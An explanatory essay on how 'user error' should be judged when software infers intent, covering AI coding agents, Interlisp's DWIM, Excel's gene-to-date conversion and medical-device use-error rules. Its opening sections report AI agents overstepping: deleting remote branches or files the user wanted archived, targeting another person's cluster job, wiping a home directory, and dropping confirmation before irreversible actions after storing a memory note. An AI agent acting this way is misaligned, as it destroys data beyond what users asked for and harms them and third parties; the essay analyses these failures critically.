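# What counts as user error when software infers what the user wants

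## What user error has meant, and what changes when software interprets a request

People call a bad outcome user error when they blame the person using a machine rather than the machine or the company that made it. That judgment is easiest to defend when the machine did exactly what the person told it to do. It is harder to defend with AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands or making payments. An agent works out for itself what the user wants and how to achieve it.

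In literal execution, software carries out a command as entered, whatever the user meant. Someone who wants to "delete the old backups" on an ordinary computer must first turn that request into a command, which might remove every file in the folder "backups" that is more than thirty days old. If the only copy of last year's accounts is among those files, the computer deletes it too. The software has not misunderstood the user, because the user chose both the folder and the thirty days.

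Suppose the same person types those four words to an AI agent. The agent finds a folder of backups, a folder of database snapshots, and a copy of the website named "site_old". It has to decide whether a snapshot counts as a backup, and whether "old" means older than a month, replaced by a newer copy, or everything except the latest. If it deletes snapshots the user needed, it does so with a command the user never typed, saw or chose. In intent inference, the agent estimates the user's goal from the request and its context, then chooses what to do. A misreading occurs when the inferred goal, or the inferred limit on the means, differs from what the user wanted.

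The example is invented, but it closely resembles real incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two involving the company's own coding agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

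### From wish to check

In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) described two gaps that a person must cross to use a machine. The person starts with a goal in their own terms and must cross the gulf of execution by translating it into whatever the machine accepts. They must then cross the gulf of evaluation by reading the machine's state and comparing it with the goal. One of his examples is a bathtub. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps control hot and cold water separately, so the bather has to work out how to set each tap.

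For the backups, the crossing has five steps, and the important difference is who takes the third one, and when.

| Step | Literal command | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Free some space without losing anything needed | The same |
| Request | A command naming a folder and an age | "Delete the old backups" |
| Interpretation | The user does it, before typing | The agent does it, after reading |
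| Action | The deletion that the user specified | A deletion that the agent chose |
| Check | The user compares the result with the wish | The user must first find out what the agent did |

"Delete the old backups" is underspecified because it fits several actions with different consequences. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts agents' responses to such requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. A wrong assumption stated at the top of a research report wastes some of the reader's time, but stating an assumption about which backups to delete doesn't help if the user reads it after the deletion.

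How often agents guess depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 kinds of software maintenance task and varied only the instruction, from one that named a unique target to phrases like "the old one" that fitted several. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the loosest references, that fell to 8.6%, and they hit a wrong target in 75.1%. Across all runs, including those where the agent did not act, the five setups overstepped in 27% to 46%. Most of the models were small and the researchers had switched confirmations off, so these rates are a poor guide to how the strongest agents behave in normal use. The large effect of vagueness is a more useful finding, as is the fact that agents acted almost as often when the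 instruction placed the work on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed the work on a contained one (65.5%).

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

The older vocabulary of error assumes that the user does the interpreting. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended, about 200 of them from his own collection. One person meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet. This is a slip, a right intention carried out wrongly. In the backup example, typing 3 days instead of 30 would be a slip.

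A mistake is a wrong intention or plan that is carried out correctly. Johnson (2020), in *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, calls mistakes "errors of conscious decision". For example, a user who believes the newest backup is complete, when in fact it failed halfway, and deletes all the others has made a mistake, even though they typed the command correctly.

A mode error is an action that would be right if the system were in a different state, and Norman classed it as a slip. In one experimental text editor, a writer who typed the word "edit" as part of a manuscript while the editor was waiting for commands deleted the whole manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion. The equivalent here is running a sensible deletion in a window connected to the live server while believing it is connected to the test machine.

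Even when software carried out commands literally, it was debatable whether such errors were the user's fault. In 1988 the Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. Norman asked why anyone had designed a command language in which one missing letter could do that. He argued that engineers should plan for human lapses as they do for radio noise, by building in error correction. By 2014, in *Error Messages Are Evil*, he wanted people to call such lapses "machine error" instead. The Raskin Center's *Modes Are Still Harmful* says just as bluntly that users who make mode errors did what they meant to do and are not at fault. The argument is strong for slips and mode errors, which are predictable and often easy to guard against. It is weaker for mistakes. A different command language could not have shown the user that the newest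 backup was bad, though a program that tested backups could have.

When software interprets the request, keyboard slips matter much less, since an agent can usually make sense of "delte the old backups". A slip that produces a different but sensible request, such as one with the wrong customer's name, still gets through. Agents also make slips, in which the goal is right but the execution is wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports of agents mishandling files, includes a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The command wiped the user's home directory, because command lines treat a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory.

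Mode errors probably get worse, because an agent has more hidden state than a text editor. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete one minor file and told it to "just do it" when it asked for confirmation. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Weeks later, that user may type a good request and expect the agent to ask for confirmation, but it no longer does. In a later test, where the task was to remove a step that reapplied access rules to a storage system, an agent without the note behaved unsafely in none of ten runs.

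Users can still choose a bad plan when software interprets their requests. If a user asks an agent to delete every backup except the newest, the agent might catch a mistake by testing that the newest one works before deleting the rest, or it might carry out the bad plan faster and more thoroughly than the user could have.

A misreading fits none of these categories, since the user had a sound intention and did what they meant to do, which was to ask. It most resembles the slip of throwing a shirt in the toilet, which Norman explained as the result of a description (some open container) too loose to pick out the right object. With an agent, the loose description is in the user's request, and the user could have fixed it by saying more, or the agent by asking. Among the 290 reports, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the model to be a cause in 168, and in 76 the model had pursued the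 wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Because people report failures and not uneventful use, these figures show what goes wrong when agents fail but not how often they fail.

### What can still be the user's fault

Users can still be at fault, most plainly when they supply false facts. Suppose a user says that the new backup has finished when it has not, and the agent deletes the old one. Even then, it matters whether the agent could have checked. Fault is harder to assign when the user leaves something out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran agents on 48 tasks with various parts of the instructions removed. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs and respected the task's limits in 98.7%. When the limits were left out, completion stayed at 77.5% but compliance dropped to 4.7%. Huang and colleagues sensibly advise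 users to state permitted operations and data access first. But their evaluator held agents to rules that nobody had told them, so the result shows the effect of leaving limits out, not whether the user should have stated them or the agent should have asked. People take some limits for granted when they give each other instructions, and the law on human agents has its own tests for when the person taking the order must ask.

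Software can detect the contradiction in a request to delete everything older than a month and keep whatever the auditors might want, even though the user seems clearly at fault. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, counts it as a failure if an agent silently drops one of two incompatible requirements, and as correct if it points out the conflict and asks. In long sessions, an agent can also lose an earlier instruction when it compresses its record of the conversation to save room, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports. A user may then look inconsistent, or silent, only because the software no longer has what they said.

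Users also often grant a system more permission than the task needs. Permission is what the system is technically able to do, as distinct from what the user asked it to do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. It is fair to call this careless on a machine that holds the only copy of something. But wide permission explains only how an agent was able to delete the snapshots, not whether the user asked it to.

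Ignoring a warning is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the routine ones, and only 13.6% caught it. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, the developer Simon Willison accepted the premise in his comments on the announcement, writing that "Confirmation fatigue is real". If nearly nine people in ten approve the dangerous command, it is hard to call any one of them unusually careless. The users who approve 97% of prompts also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do read some things. Approving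 a permanent deletion after a single clear question should count against a user more than approving the fifty-first routine prompt.

Last, a user may have failed to check when checking was feasible. For a deletion, the user needs to check before it happens and needs something to look at. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) objects that agents typically proceed in silence, with no log of their assumptions and no chance for a person to step in. The maker partly decides whether that chance exists. Ji and colleagues ran one model inside two programs, and it asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one and 10.5% in the other. Users of the first program would have had many more chances to be careful.

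### The legal vocabulary

In law, negligence is carelessness for which someone can be held responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant in the United States must ordinarily prove that the other side owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind that the law recognises. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. A user who loses their own backups is the potential claimant, so the software's maker could use their carelessness as a defence. If the backups belonged to the user's customers, the customers might sue the user for the same carelessness.

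Product liability does not require proof that the seller was careless. Its usual American statement is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which recognises three kinds of defect. The text appears in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however much care the maker took. A corrupted update that made one customer's agent behave unlike all the others would be an example.
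- A product is defective in design when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. For the backup agent the alternative might be a list to approve, or a bin that keeps deleted files for a month.
- A warning defect has the same structure, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. The maker might have failed to mention that the agent can reach the live server.

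The choice between them can decide a case. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup hit two parked cars in 1999. He said the rear axle assembly had come apart and caused the crash, but Ford said the damage to the assembly was a result of the crash. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. A malfunction alone did not prove a defect. An agent that misreads a request will often be working as built, and every other copy might do the same. The claimant would then have to challenge the design, and would probably have to identify a better one. Claims over lost data face a further obstacle, since courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss.

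Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but should have expected and designed for. Standing on a kitchen chair is a common example, and approving prompts without reading them is a good candidate. Medical device regulators have a related term, "use error", which does not imply blame. Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage and reduces damages to match. If a court assigns 20% of the responsibility for a user's $50,000 loss to the user and 80% to the maker, the user recovers $40,000.

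### Cause, blame and payment

In 1989 Exxon fired a computer operator in Houston who had erased computer copies of thousands of documents, some of them potentially important to the Alaskan oil spill. The operator said that he was a scapegoat and that none of the tapes carried a "Do Not Destroy" label. Norman, who retells the story, thought the published details too thin for a conclusion, but they show that the phrase "user error" combines three questions. The first is what caused the loss, and nobody disputed that the operator had erased the tapes. The second is who deserved the blame, which was disputed and depended on whose job it was to protect the tapes. The third is who should pay for the missing documents, and answering the first two does not settle it.

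Institutions often keep these questions apart on purpose. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents, and a statute bars the use of its reports in legal proceedings to determine culpability. The law can also require someone to pay who is not to blame. An employer may have to pay when an employee drives carelessly on company business, and a seller may have to pay for a defective product even if it took every possible care. One reason courts give for the seller's liability is that a business is often better able than an injured customer to bear the loss or insure against it.

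Asking what caused the loss of the deleted snapshots does little to settle whether it was user error, because the loss had several causes. It would not have happened without the user's request, the agent's reading of "old", the permission that let the agent into the folder, or the maker's decision not to show a list first. Calling the outcome user error singles out one of these causes, assigns blame to it, and makes the user bear the financial loss. Each of those steps needs its own argument. A user who clicked through the fifty-first prompt without reading it may deserve some of the blame and still have a fair claim to compensation for most of the loss.

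## Interlisp and Excel: two programs that guessed

Programs were guessing what their users meant decades before AI agents existed. One of the earliest was DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which Warren Teitelman wrote for the version of the Lisp programming language that became Interlisp. Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968, while Teitelman's 2008 account, *History of Interlisp*, gives 1970. DWIM repaired typing errors in programs and commands. Microsoft's spreadsheet Excel also guesses, and for years it turned some gene names into dates. Both programs usually guessed right, and their rules are simple enough to trace a bad guess from the keystroke to the damage it caused.

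### How DWIM decided

DWIM ran only after an error occurred. Interlisp ordinarily stopped and reported an error when it reached an undefined function or a variable with no value. With DWIM switched on, it called DWIM first. If DWIM found a correction, the program continued as though the error had never happened. Otherwise, Interlisp reported the error as usual.

DWIM looked for a correction by comparing the unknown name with names that made sense in the context. Interlisp kept lists of the functions and variables the user had been working with, and moved a name to the front of its list when DWIM picked it as a correction. If the unknown name was a variable inside a function, DWIM tried that function's own variables first.

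The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter gives the formula for the comparison. DWIM counted the disagreements between two words, divided by the length of the longer word, and subtracted the result from one. It normally required a closeness of at least 70%. Doubled letters cost nothing, and neither did a simple swap of neighbouring letters if the words otherwise matched. Applied to some of the manual's own examples, the formula gives:

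| Typed | Nearest known name | Closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACCT | FACT | 100% | Correction |
| ITIMS | ITIMES | 83% | Correction |
| CS | CONS | 50% | Error stands |
| CONZ | CONS and COND | 75% each | Error stands |

CONZ is close enough to two real functions to be a misspelling of either, but it is equally close to both, so DWIM did not pick one. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested often went ahead despite the same kind of ambiguity, when "the old one" fitted several targets.

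ITIMS comes from the manual's main example, in which a user defines a function, FACT, to compute factorials and makes five errors. The user then asks for FACT of 3. When Interlisp reaches ITIMS, it finds no such function and calls DWIM. The multiplication function ITIMES has six letters and the user has left one out, so the closeness is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. DWIM prints "ITIMS [IN FACT] -> ITIMES", using the arrow to warn the user that their program is changing. It replaces the name in the stored definition, and the calculation continues. DWIM repairs the other four errors in the same run, so the computer prints the right answer, 6, and the user has a working program.

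That was trusting mode, in which DWIM made most corrections without asking. In cautious mode, the initial setting, it printed the proposed correction with a question mark and waited. The user could accept it, refuse it, or press the space bar for unlimited time to think. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM gave the default answer, which for spelling corrections was initially yes. In the manual's cautious run of FACT, the user answers three of the five questions and DWIM answers the other two. Teitelman considered this a benefit, recalling people who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

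DWIM handled some corrections the same way in both modes. Even in trusting mode, it asked before repairing a program in which someone had typed 9 for a left parenthesis, since that repair rearranged the whole expression. If a command typed for immediate execution contained an ordinary misspelling, DWIM printed the corrected name and ran the command without asking, even in cautious mode. In the 1972 conference paper *Automated programmering*, Teitelman explained that DWIM took more care when a correction involved the user's program.

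Whether DWIM asked the user before making a correction depended mainly on where the error was and what kind it was, and hardly at all on what the corrected command would do. It treated a misspelled command to delete something the same as a misspelled command to print something. The one exception was a repair that required evaluating part of an expression a second time. DWIM asked before making such a repair unless every function involved was on a list of functions that were safe to repeat. The manual gives no sign of a similar list for typed commands, where a user was at least as likely to be deleting something.

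### The case for guessing, and the critics

Teitelman thought people's time was worth more than the computer's. As a beginner in 1960, he was appalled when a Fortran compiler reported that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. He wondered why a compiler that could identify the misspelling did not accept the word and continue. Years later, when his teletype's sticking keys were doubling his letters, it occurred to him that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant to type without knowing what the program was for. In the 1972 paper he added that the interruption was a bigger problem than retyping the line, because a programmer already thinking several steps ahead had to drop that train of thought and go back.

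He also argued that wrong guesses were harmless. DWIM acted only after an error, so the user would have had to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could interrupt the computation, undo the correction and make the right one, and be no worse off than without DWIM. This is a good argument when the effects of a wrong guess can be undone. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual describes an exception, in which a wrong correction might start a destructive operation and lose information before the user could stop it. According to the manual, this had not yet happened, a claim already made in the *DWIM* chapter of the 1983 edition.

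The critics' best-known complaint was that DWIM suited one typist. *HOPL2 Uncut*, a long draft of Gabriel and Steele's history of Lisp, reports that supporters of the rival dialect MacLisp thought DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own errors and called it "Do What Teitelman Means". The draft adds "rightly or wrongly", which is fair, because the critics were partisans and nobody seems to have measured it. The design gives the charge some support. DWIM's allowance for doubled letters fits the sticking keys, and its parenthesis repair fitted a particular keyboard. Steele and Gabriel's *The Evolution of Lisp* notes that DWIM had to change when newer keyboards moved the left parenthesis from 8 to 9.

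However, Interlisp let users tell DWIM which keys their parentheses were on and whether they were fast typists, who swap letters more often. The 1972 paper reports usage figures from eight people at several research sites, so Teitelman was not its only user, but it may not have served the others well. The manual claims that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", while Durchholz (2001), in the newsgroup post *"Near Miss" error handling?*, recalled that the corrected code was usually worse than the original. Neither source counts right and wrong corrections, and Durchholz was writing from memory long afterwards. The manual's claim is easier to believe for small spelling errors, because the scoring was strict.

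### The "delete *$" story

The story that made DWIM notorious concerns the exception in the manual. It comes from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, and FOLDOC's *DWIM*, an entry in an online computing dictionary, reprints it. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto research centre where he then worked. The text editor there marked backup files by ending their names with "$". A colleague who wanted to free disk space typed "delete *$", meaning every file whose name ended that way.

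DWIM reported that it had found no such files and was assuming he meant "delete *", then began deleting everything on the disk. He stopped the machine after losing about half a dozen files. He later said he had been tempted to tie Teitelman to a chair in front of his own workstation and type the command twice.

If it happened that way, the colleague made no error. His command was correct and should have deleted nothing. DWIM treated the empty result as evidence of a typing error, although executing the command literally would have done what he asked. It announced its guess only as the deletion began, so even if he had read the message carefully, he would have learned only why his files were disappearing.

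The story is poorly documented, with no date or named victim. An early version of the glossary, *The Jargon File*, compiled by Steele, Finkel and colleagues, has an entry for DWIM without the story, so someone added it later. In his 2008 account, Teitelman admits that some people reviled DWIM but doesn't mention the incident. The details also vary, as they often do in folklore. The version in the message board post *A story about the history of IT I can't trace* involves a different command, is set at MIT or Stanford, and has the user lose an entire home directory.

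The details don't quite fit the documented DWIM either. By the manual's arithmetic, "*$" and "*" agree on one character out of two, or 50%, which is below the usual 70% threshold. The story could still be true, because the feature belonged to the command interpreter and may have had its own rule. For the same reason, the manual's statement that no destructive incident had occurred could be true of Interlisp even if a colleague had to restore his files. Something like the story probably happened, but it is safer to use it as an illustration than as a record.

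Programmers still cite it. Corderoy (2020), in *V9 shell*, a post to a Unix history mailing list, quotes it in a discussion that began with Doug McIlroy's remark that "silent correction is a terrible idea". In an arguably worse example from the thread, a user tries to move to one folder, the system corrects the name and moves to a different one, and the user's next command, typed without error, deletes everything there. Teitelman defended DWIM by comparing each bad correction with the error it replaced, which did not account for a bad correction that changed what the next good command would do.

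### How a gene became a date

Excel guesses without waiting for an error. If an entry in an ordinary cell looks like a date, Excel stores it as a date. Most people who type "Sept 2" want a date, but SEPT2 was also the official symbol for the human gene septin 2, and MARCH1 was the symbol for another gene. When a biologist typed or pasted SEPT2 into a spreadsheet, or opened a text file that contained it, Excel displayed "2-Sep" and stored a count of days, which was 42615 if the entry was made in 2016.

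Biologists knew early that Excel could corrupt their data. In *Mistaken identifiers*, Zeeberg and colleagues (2004) traced odd entries in their own data to Excel and found that it turned at least 30 gene names into dates. It also damaged about 2,000 identifiers from the Japanese institute RIKEN. For example, 2310009E13 became 2.31E+19 because Excel treated the E as "times ten to the power of". Zeeberg and colleagues published workarounds and warned other users.

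Twelve years later, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, counted how often these errors were published. Their software screened 35,175 supplementary Excel files, the data tables that accompany scientific papers, published by 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. It found 7,467 gene lists attached to 3,597 papers. The researchers then opened each suspect file to confirm the error, and found converted gene names in 987 files from 704 papers, or 19.6% of the papers with gene lists.

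Abeysooriya and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned*, checked whether the publicity had helped. They scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 in the open archive PubMed Central and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists (30.9%). The sample was wider, and improved software also caught names that had turned into five-digit numbers such as 42615, so the higher percentage does not mean biologists had become more careless. But errors kept accumulating after 2016, so the warning had done little.

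Both studies counted a paper as affected if even one gene name had changed. They did not show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, and researchers would often have done the analysis in other software before making the table. The harm falls mostly on people who reuse the tables and lose a gene without noticing.

### "The researchers should have checked"

Scientists are responsible for what they publish, so they are partly to blame if nobody checked the table, particularly after 2004. A specialist in genetic data is more to blame than a clinician who made one spreadsheet. The degree of blame depends on what the user could have seen and done.

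Anyone who reaches "2-Sep" in a column of gene symbols can see it is wrong, but a full list of human genes runs to about 20,000 rows. Excel displayed no message when it converted a name, whereas DWIM at least printed an arrow. Ziemann and colleagues suggested copying the column into a new sheet and sorting it, which brings the converted names to the top as numbers. This test takes under a minute, but only someone who already suspects the problem would think to run it. Co-authors, reviewers and editors also had the chance to look at those 704 papers. Carelessness by any one person is a weak explanation for an error that so many people missed, much as it was for the testers who approved a dangerous command among routine ones.

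A researcher who noticed the change at once could undo it, but reversing it later was often impossible. After the file had been saved and closed, formatting the cell as text produced 42615, not SEPT2. Researchers could not always work out the original name from the date, because the genes MARCH1 and MARC1 both became "1-Mar". The only dependable remedy was to return to the original data, if the researcher still had it.

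Users who knew how could avoid the conversion by setting the column to text before entering anything, or by specifying text in Excel's import tool. Double-clicking a data file skipped both precautions, and Excel converted the entries before the user saw the first row. A careful researcher could also send a clean file to a colleague who opened it, saved it and sent it back with entries changed to dates. Until 2023 Excel had no general setting to turn the conversion off.

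Microsoft could have prevented the errors with the least effort. It would have had to build a switch only once, while each researcher had to remember the precaution for every file, indefinitely. Microsoft had a reason to keep date conversion, since abolishing it would have annoyed far more people than it helped, but an optional switch would not have affected those people. A better design was clearly feasible, because Google Sheets left the same gene names unchanged when Ziemann and colleagues tried them. Journals were the next best placed to prevent the errors, since they could have run screening software on every submission. Under the verdict of user error, the blame falls on individual researchers, whose way of preventing the errors took the most work and was the least reliable.

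The users adapted first, by renaming genes. In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the symbols for human genes, published new guidelines that took account of how software handles a symbol. Bruford and colleagues (2020) reported in *Guidelines for human gene nomenclature* that the committee had changed all the symbols that Excel converted to dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. The Verge reported that 27 genes had been renamed over the preceding year. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told the site that genetics was a small part of what people used Excel for and that Microsoft had little incentive to alter a feature that so many others relied on. Renaming was sensible for a committee that could not change Excel, but it did not fix the RIKEN identifiers or the old symbols in thousands of existing datasets.

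In October 2023, nineteen years after Zeeberg and colleagues described the problem, Microsoft added settings to Excel for Windows and Mac that let users switch off several automatic conversions separately, including those that turn letters and digits into a date and those that read an E as an exponent. Another setting makes Excel warn users about conversions when it opens certain text files, roughly as cautious mode had done for Lisp programmers half a century earlier. Microsoft left the conversions on by default, so a biologist who opened an old list containing SEPT2 would still get a date unless they knew to change the setting.

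## Medical devices: how regulators classify a user's error

Microsoft took nineteen years to give Excel users a way to prevent an error they kept making. Medical device makers have less freedom to wait, because regulators expect them to look for such errors before they sell a device. The reasoning behind that expectation predates software and comes from military aviation.

### Pilots who reached for the wrong lever

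In December 1945 the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field, an Air Force research base in Ohio, began studying pilots' mistakes. The psychologist Paul Fitts and Captain Richard Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or seen someone else make, in operating a cockpit control. They collected 460 accounts and sorted them by what went wrong in operating the control. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) published a long summary of the results.

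| Type of error | What the pilot did | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Operated the wrong control, or could not identify the right one | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too fast, too slowly, to the wrong position or out of sequence | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting | Failed to check, unlock or use a control in time | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal | Moved a control in the wrong direction | 27 | 6% |
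| Unintentional activation | Operated a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Unable to reach | Could not reach a control, or had an accident or near miss while reaching for it | 14 | 3% |

The largest group of substitutions, 89 accounts, involved the levers for throttle, propeller and fuel mixture. In a B-25 bomber they ran in that order from left to right. In a C-47 transport the propeller levers were on the left and the throttles in the centre, and in a C-82 the mixture levers were on the left. One pilot was about to land short in a C-47 and wanted more power. Because he was used to the B-25, he reached to the left and pushed the propeller control. In another 72 accounts, pilots confused the flap control with the wheel control, and they often explained that the two were close together.

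Fitts and Jones estimated that more than half of the control errors came directly or indirectly from this lack of uniformity. They also suspected that pilots with thousands of hours in one or two older models were more likely than novices to grab the wrong lever in a new aircraft.

In one account, a P-47 pilot on his first combat mission was nearly home when his engine faltered. He switched fuel tanks, but left the switch halfway between the two, where it supplied too little fuel. The engine quit, and he crashed into a river and drowned. The verdict was "100 percent pilot error". The pilot who reported the accident disagreed, because the pilot who died had been frightened and thought he had turned the switch all the way.

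The study relied on voluntary accounts, and nobody counted the flights without errors, so it gives no error rates and cannot show that careful pilots erred as often as careless ones. Fitts and Jones also assumed from the start that cockpit design caused many accidents, so their estimate is not an independent test of that assumption. But the lever mix-ups followed the differences between cockpits, which carelessness alone would not explain. In *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, a companion report on 270 misread instruments, Fitts and Jones (1947) found errors among pilots of every level of experience and concluded that better instruments should eliminate most of them. For controls, they recommended a standard arrangement and knobs that a pilot could tell apart by touch.

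### Normal use, use error and abnormal use

Human factors engineering, also called usability engineering, is the practice of designing equipment around what people can be expected to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a procedure for it in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The international equivalent is the standard IEC 62366-1, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2015 and amended in *Medical devices* (2020).

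The FDA defines a use error as a user's action, or failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. Device failure must not be the only cause of that result, and the result must have led to harm or been capable of doing so. The definition applies regardless of how careful the user was.

*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), an FDA draft that the agency has since replaced, defines normal use as operating a device according to its instructions, or according to accepted practice if it has none. The IEC standard counts both correct use and use error as normal use, even though this definition seems to exclude errors. Someone who mistypes a dose is still trying to do what the instructions describe.

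Abnormal use is an intentional act or omission, such as sabotage or reckless use, that the manufacturer could not reasonably have controlled through the design of the interface. A nurse who silences an alarm because it sounds falsely every ten minutes does so on purpose, but this is not abnormal use, because the manufacturer could have built a better alarm. The FDA counts bad habits among the hazards a manufacturer should deal with if the manufacturer could have anticipated them and designed for them.

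Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* objects that the FDA reserves the term for abuse and sabotage, while the international definition is much broader. The standard's 2020 wording narrows the gap because, like the FDA's, it requires the act to be beyond reasonable control by design. However, the standard's examples include deliberately disregarding safety information, and a maker could try to stretch that to cover many dismissed warnings.

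The 2015 standard also dropped an older classification that separated slips from mistakes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong units. People argued over whether the user had not looked properly or had not known the difference between the units. The institute concedes that the answer can affect the remedy, but the maker has to deal with the error either way.

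### Ten times the intended dose

Suppose a doctor orders a drug at 5.0 millilitres an hour through an infusion pump, which delivers fluid into a patient's body at a programmed rate. The nurse leaves out the decimal point and types 50. The pump accepts the number and delivers ten times the intended dose.

This is a use error. The maker expected her to enter the ordered rate, she expected the pump to deliver 5.0, the pump worked, and the patient could die. If she had correctly typed 50 for another patient and the pump had registered 500, that patient would also get ten times the ordered dose, but the cause would be a device failure. The FDA has described a real software defect of this kind, called "key bounce", in which a pump occasionally recorded one press of the zero key as two. If the screen showed 500 and the nurse pressed start without looking, the failure and her omission would both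 have contributed. The FDA's guidance allows for such mixed hazards.

The maker should have dealt with the missing decimal point before selling the pump. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker breaks the use of the pump into tasks. The nurse reads the order, selects the drug, types the rate, checks the display and presses start.
2. For each task, a team that includes someone with experience of using pumps asks what the user might get wrong. It can work upwards from a missing decimal point to an overdose, or downwards from an overdose to everything that might cause one. It also looks through complaints and recalls involving similar pumps.
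3. The maker ranks the errors by how much harm they could do. The FDA prefers severity to probability here, because the likelihood of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors come to light only when someone watches people use the device. Typing the rate is a "critical task", since getting it wrong could cause serious harm.
4. The maker changes the design. The pump might store a maximum rate for each drug and refuse anything higher, or ask for the total dose as well and compare the two. A warning in the manual is a weaker remedy, because the nurse may not have the manual to hand, and training depends on her memory.
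5. The maker tests the pump on people who resemble its real users, doing realistic tasks. Company employees can take part in early trials but not in the final validation test. If that test exposes a design flaw, it has in effect become another early trial, and the maker has more work to do.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but separate US regulations require makers of certain devices to validate their designs. A device that complies with the IEC standard is presumed to be acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence shows otherwise. A run of tenfold overdoses after the pump went on sale would be such evidence.

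The same wrong rate could count as abnormal use only if the nurse set it knowingly. He might, for example, know the order is 5.0 but set 50 so that the infusion finishes before his shift ends. If the pump refuses that rate and he gets round the limit by selecting a different drug, the maker has probably done what it reasonably could. If the pump accepts 50, the maker will struggle to call this abnormal use, however reckless the nurse was, because a limit would have stopped him.

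Infusion pumps had a poor safety record when the FDA decided to put more pressure on their makers. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009. Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, which covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). These figures are a poor measure of the risk to any one patient, because a report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million pumps.

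The FDA accepted that user error might explain some of the events, but concluded that many were related to poor design and engineering, which could also cause user errors. For example, some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The FDA had issued an earlier version of its guidance in 2000, and in 2010 it moved to require more design information and testing from pump makers. The agency later reported on its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page that it had carried out its planned actions, but this does not establish that fewer patients were harmed.

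### Does this let careless users off?

One objection is that a nurse who knows the pump will catch her errors has less reason to check the number, and that some people are more careless than others. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report on the Air Force research, noted that some pilots made more errors than others. It quoted no one who opposed better cockpits, but Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, wanted more training as well as standard controls.

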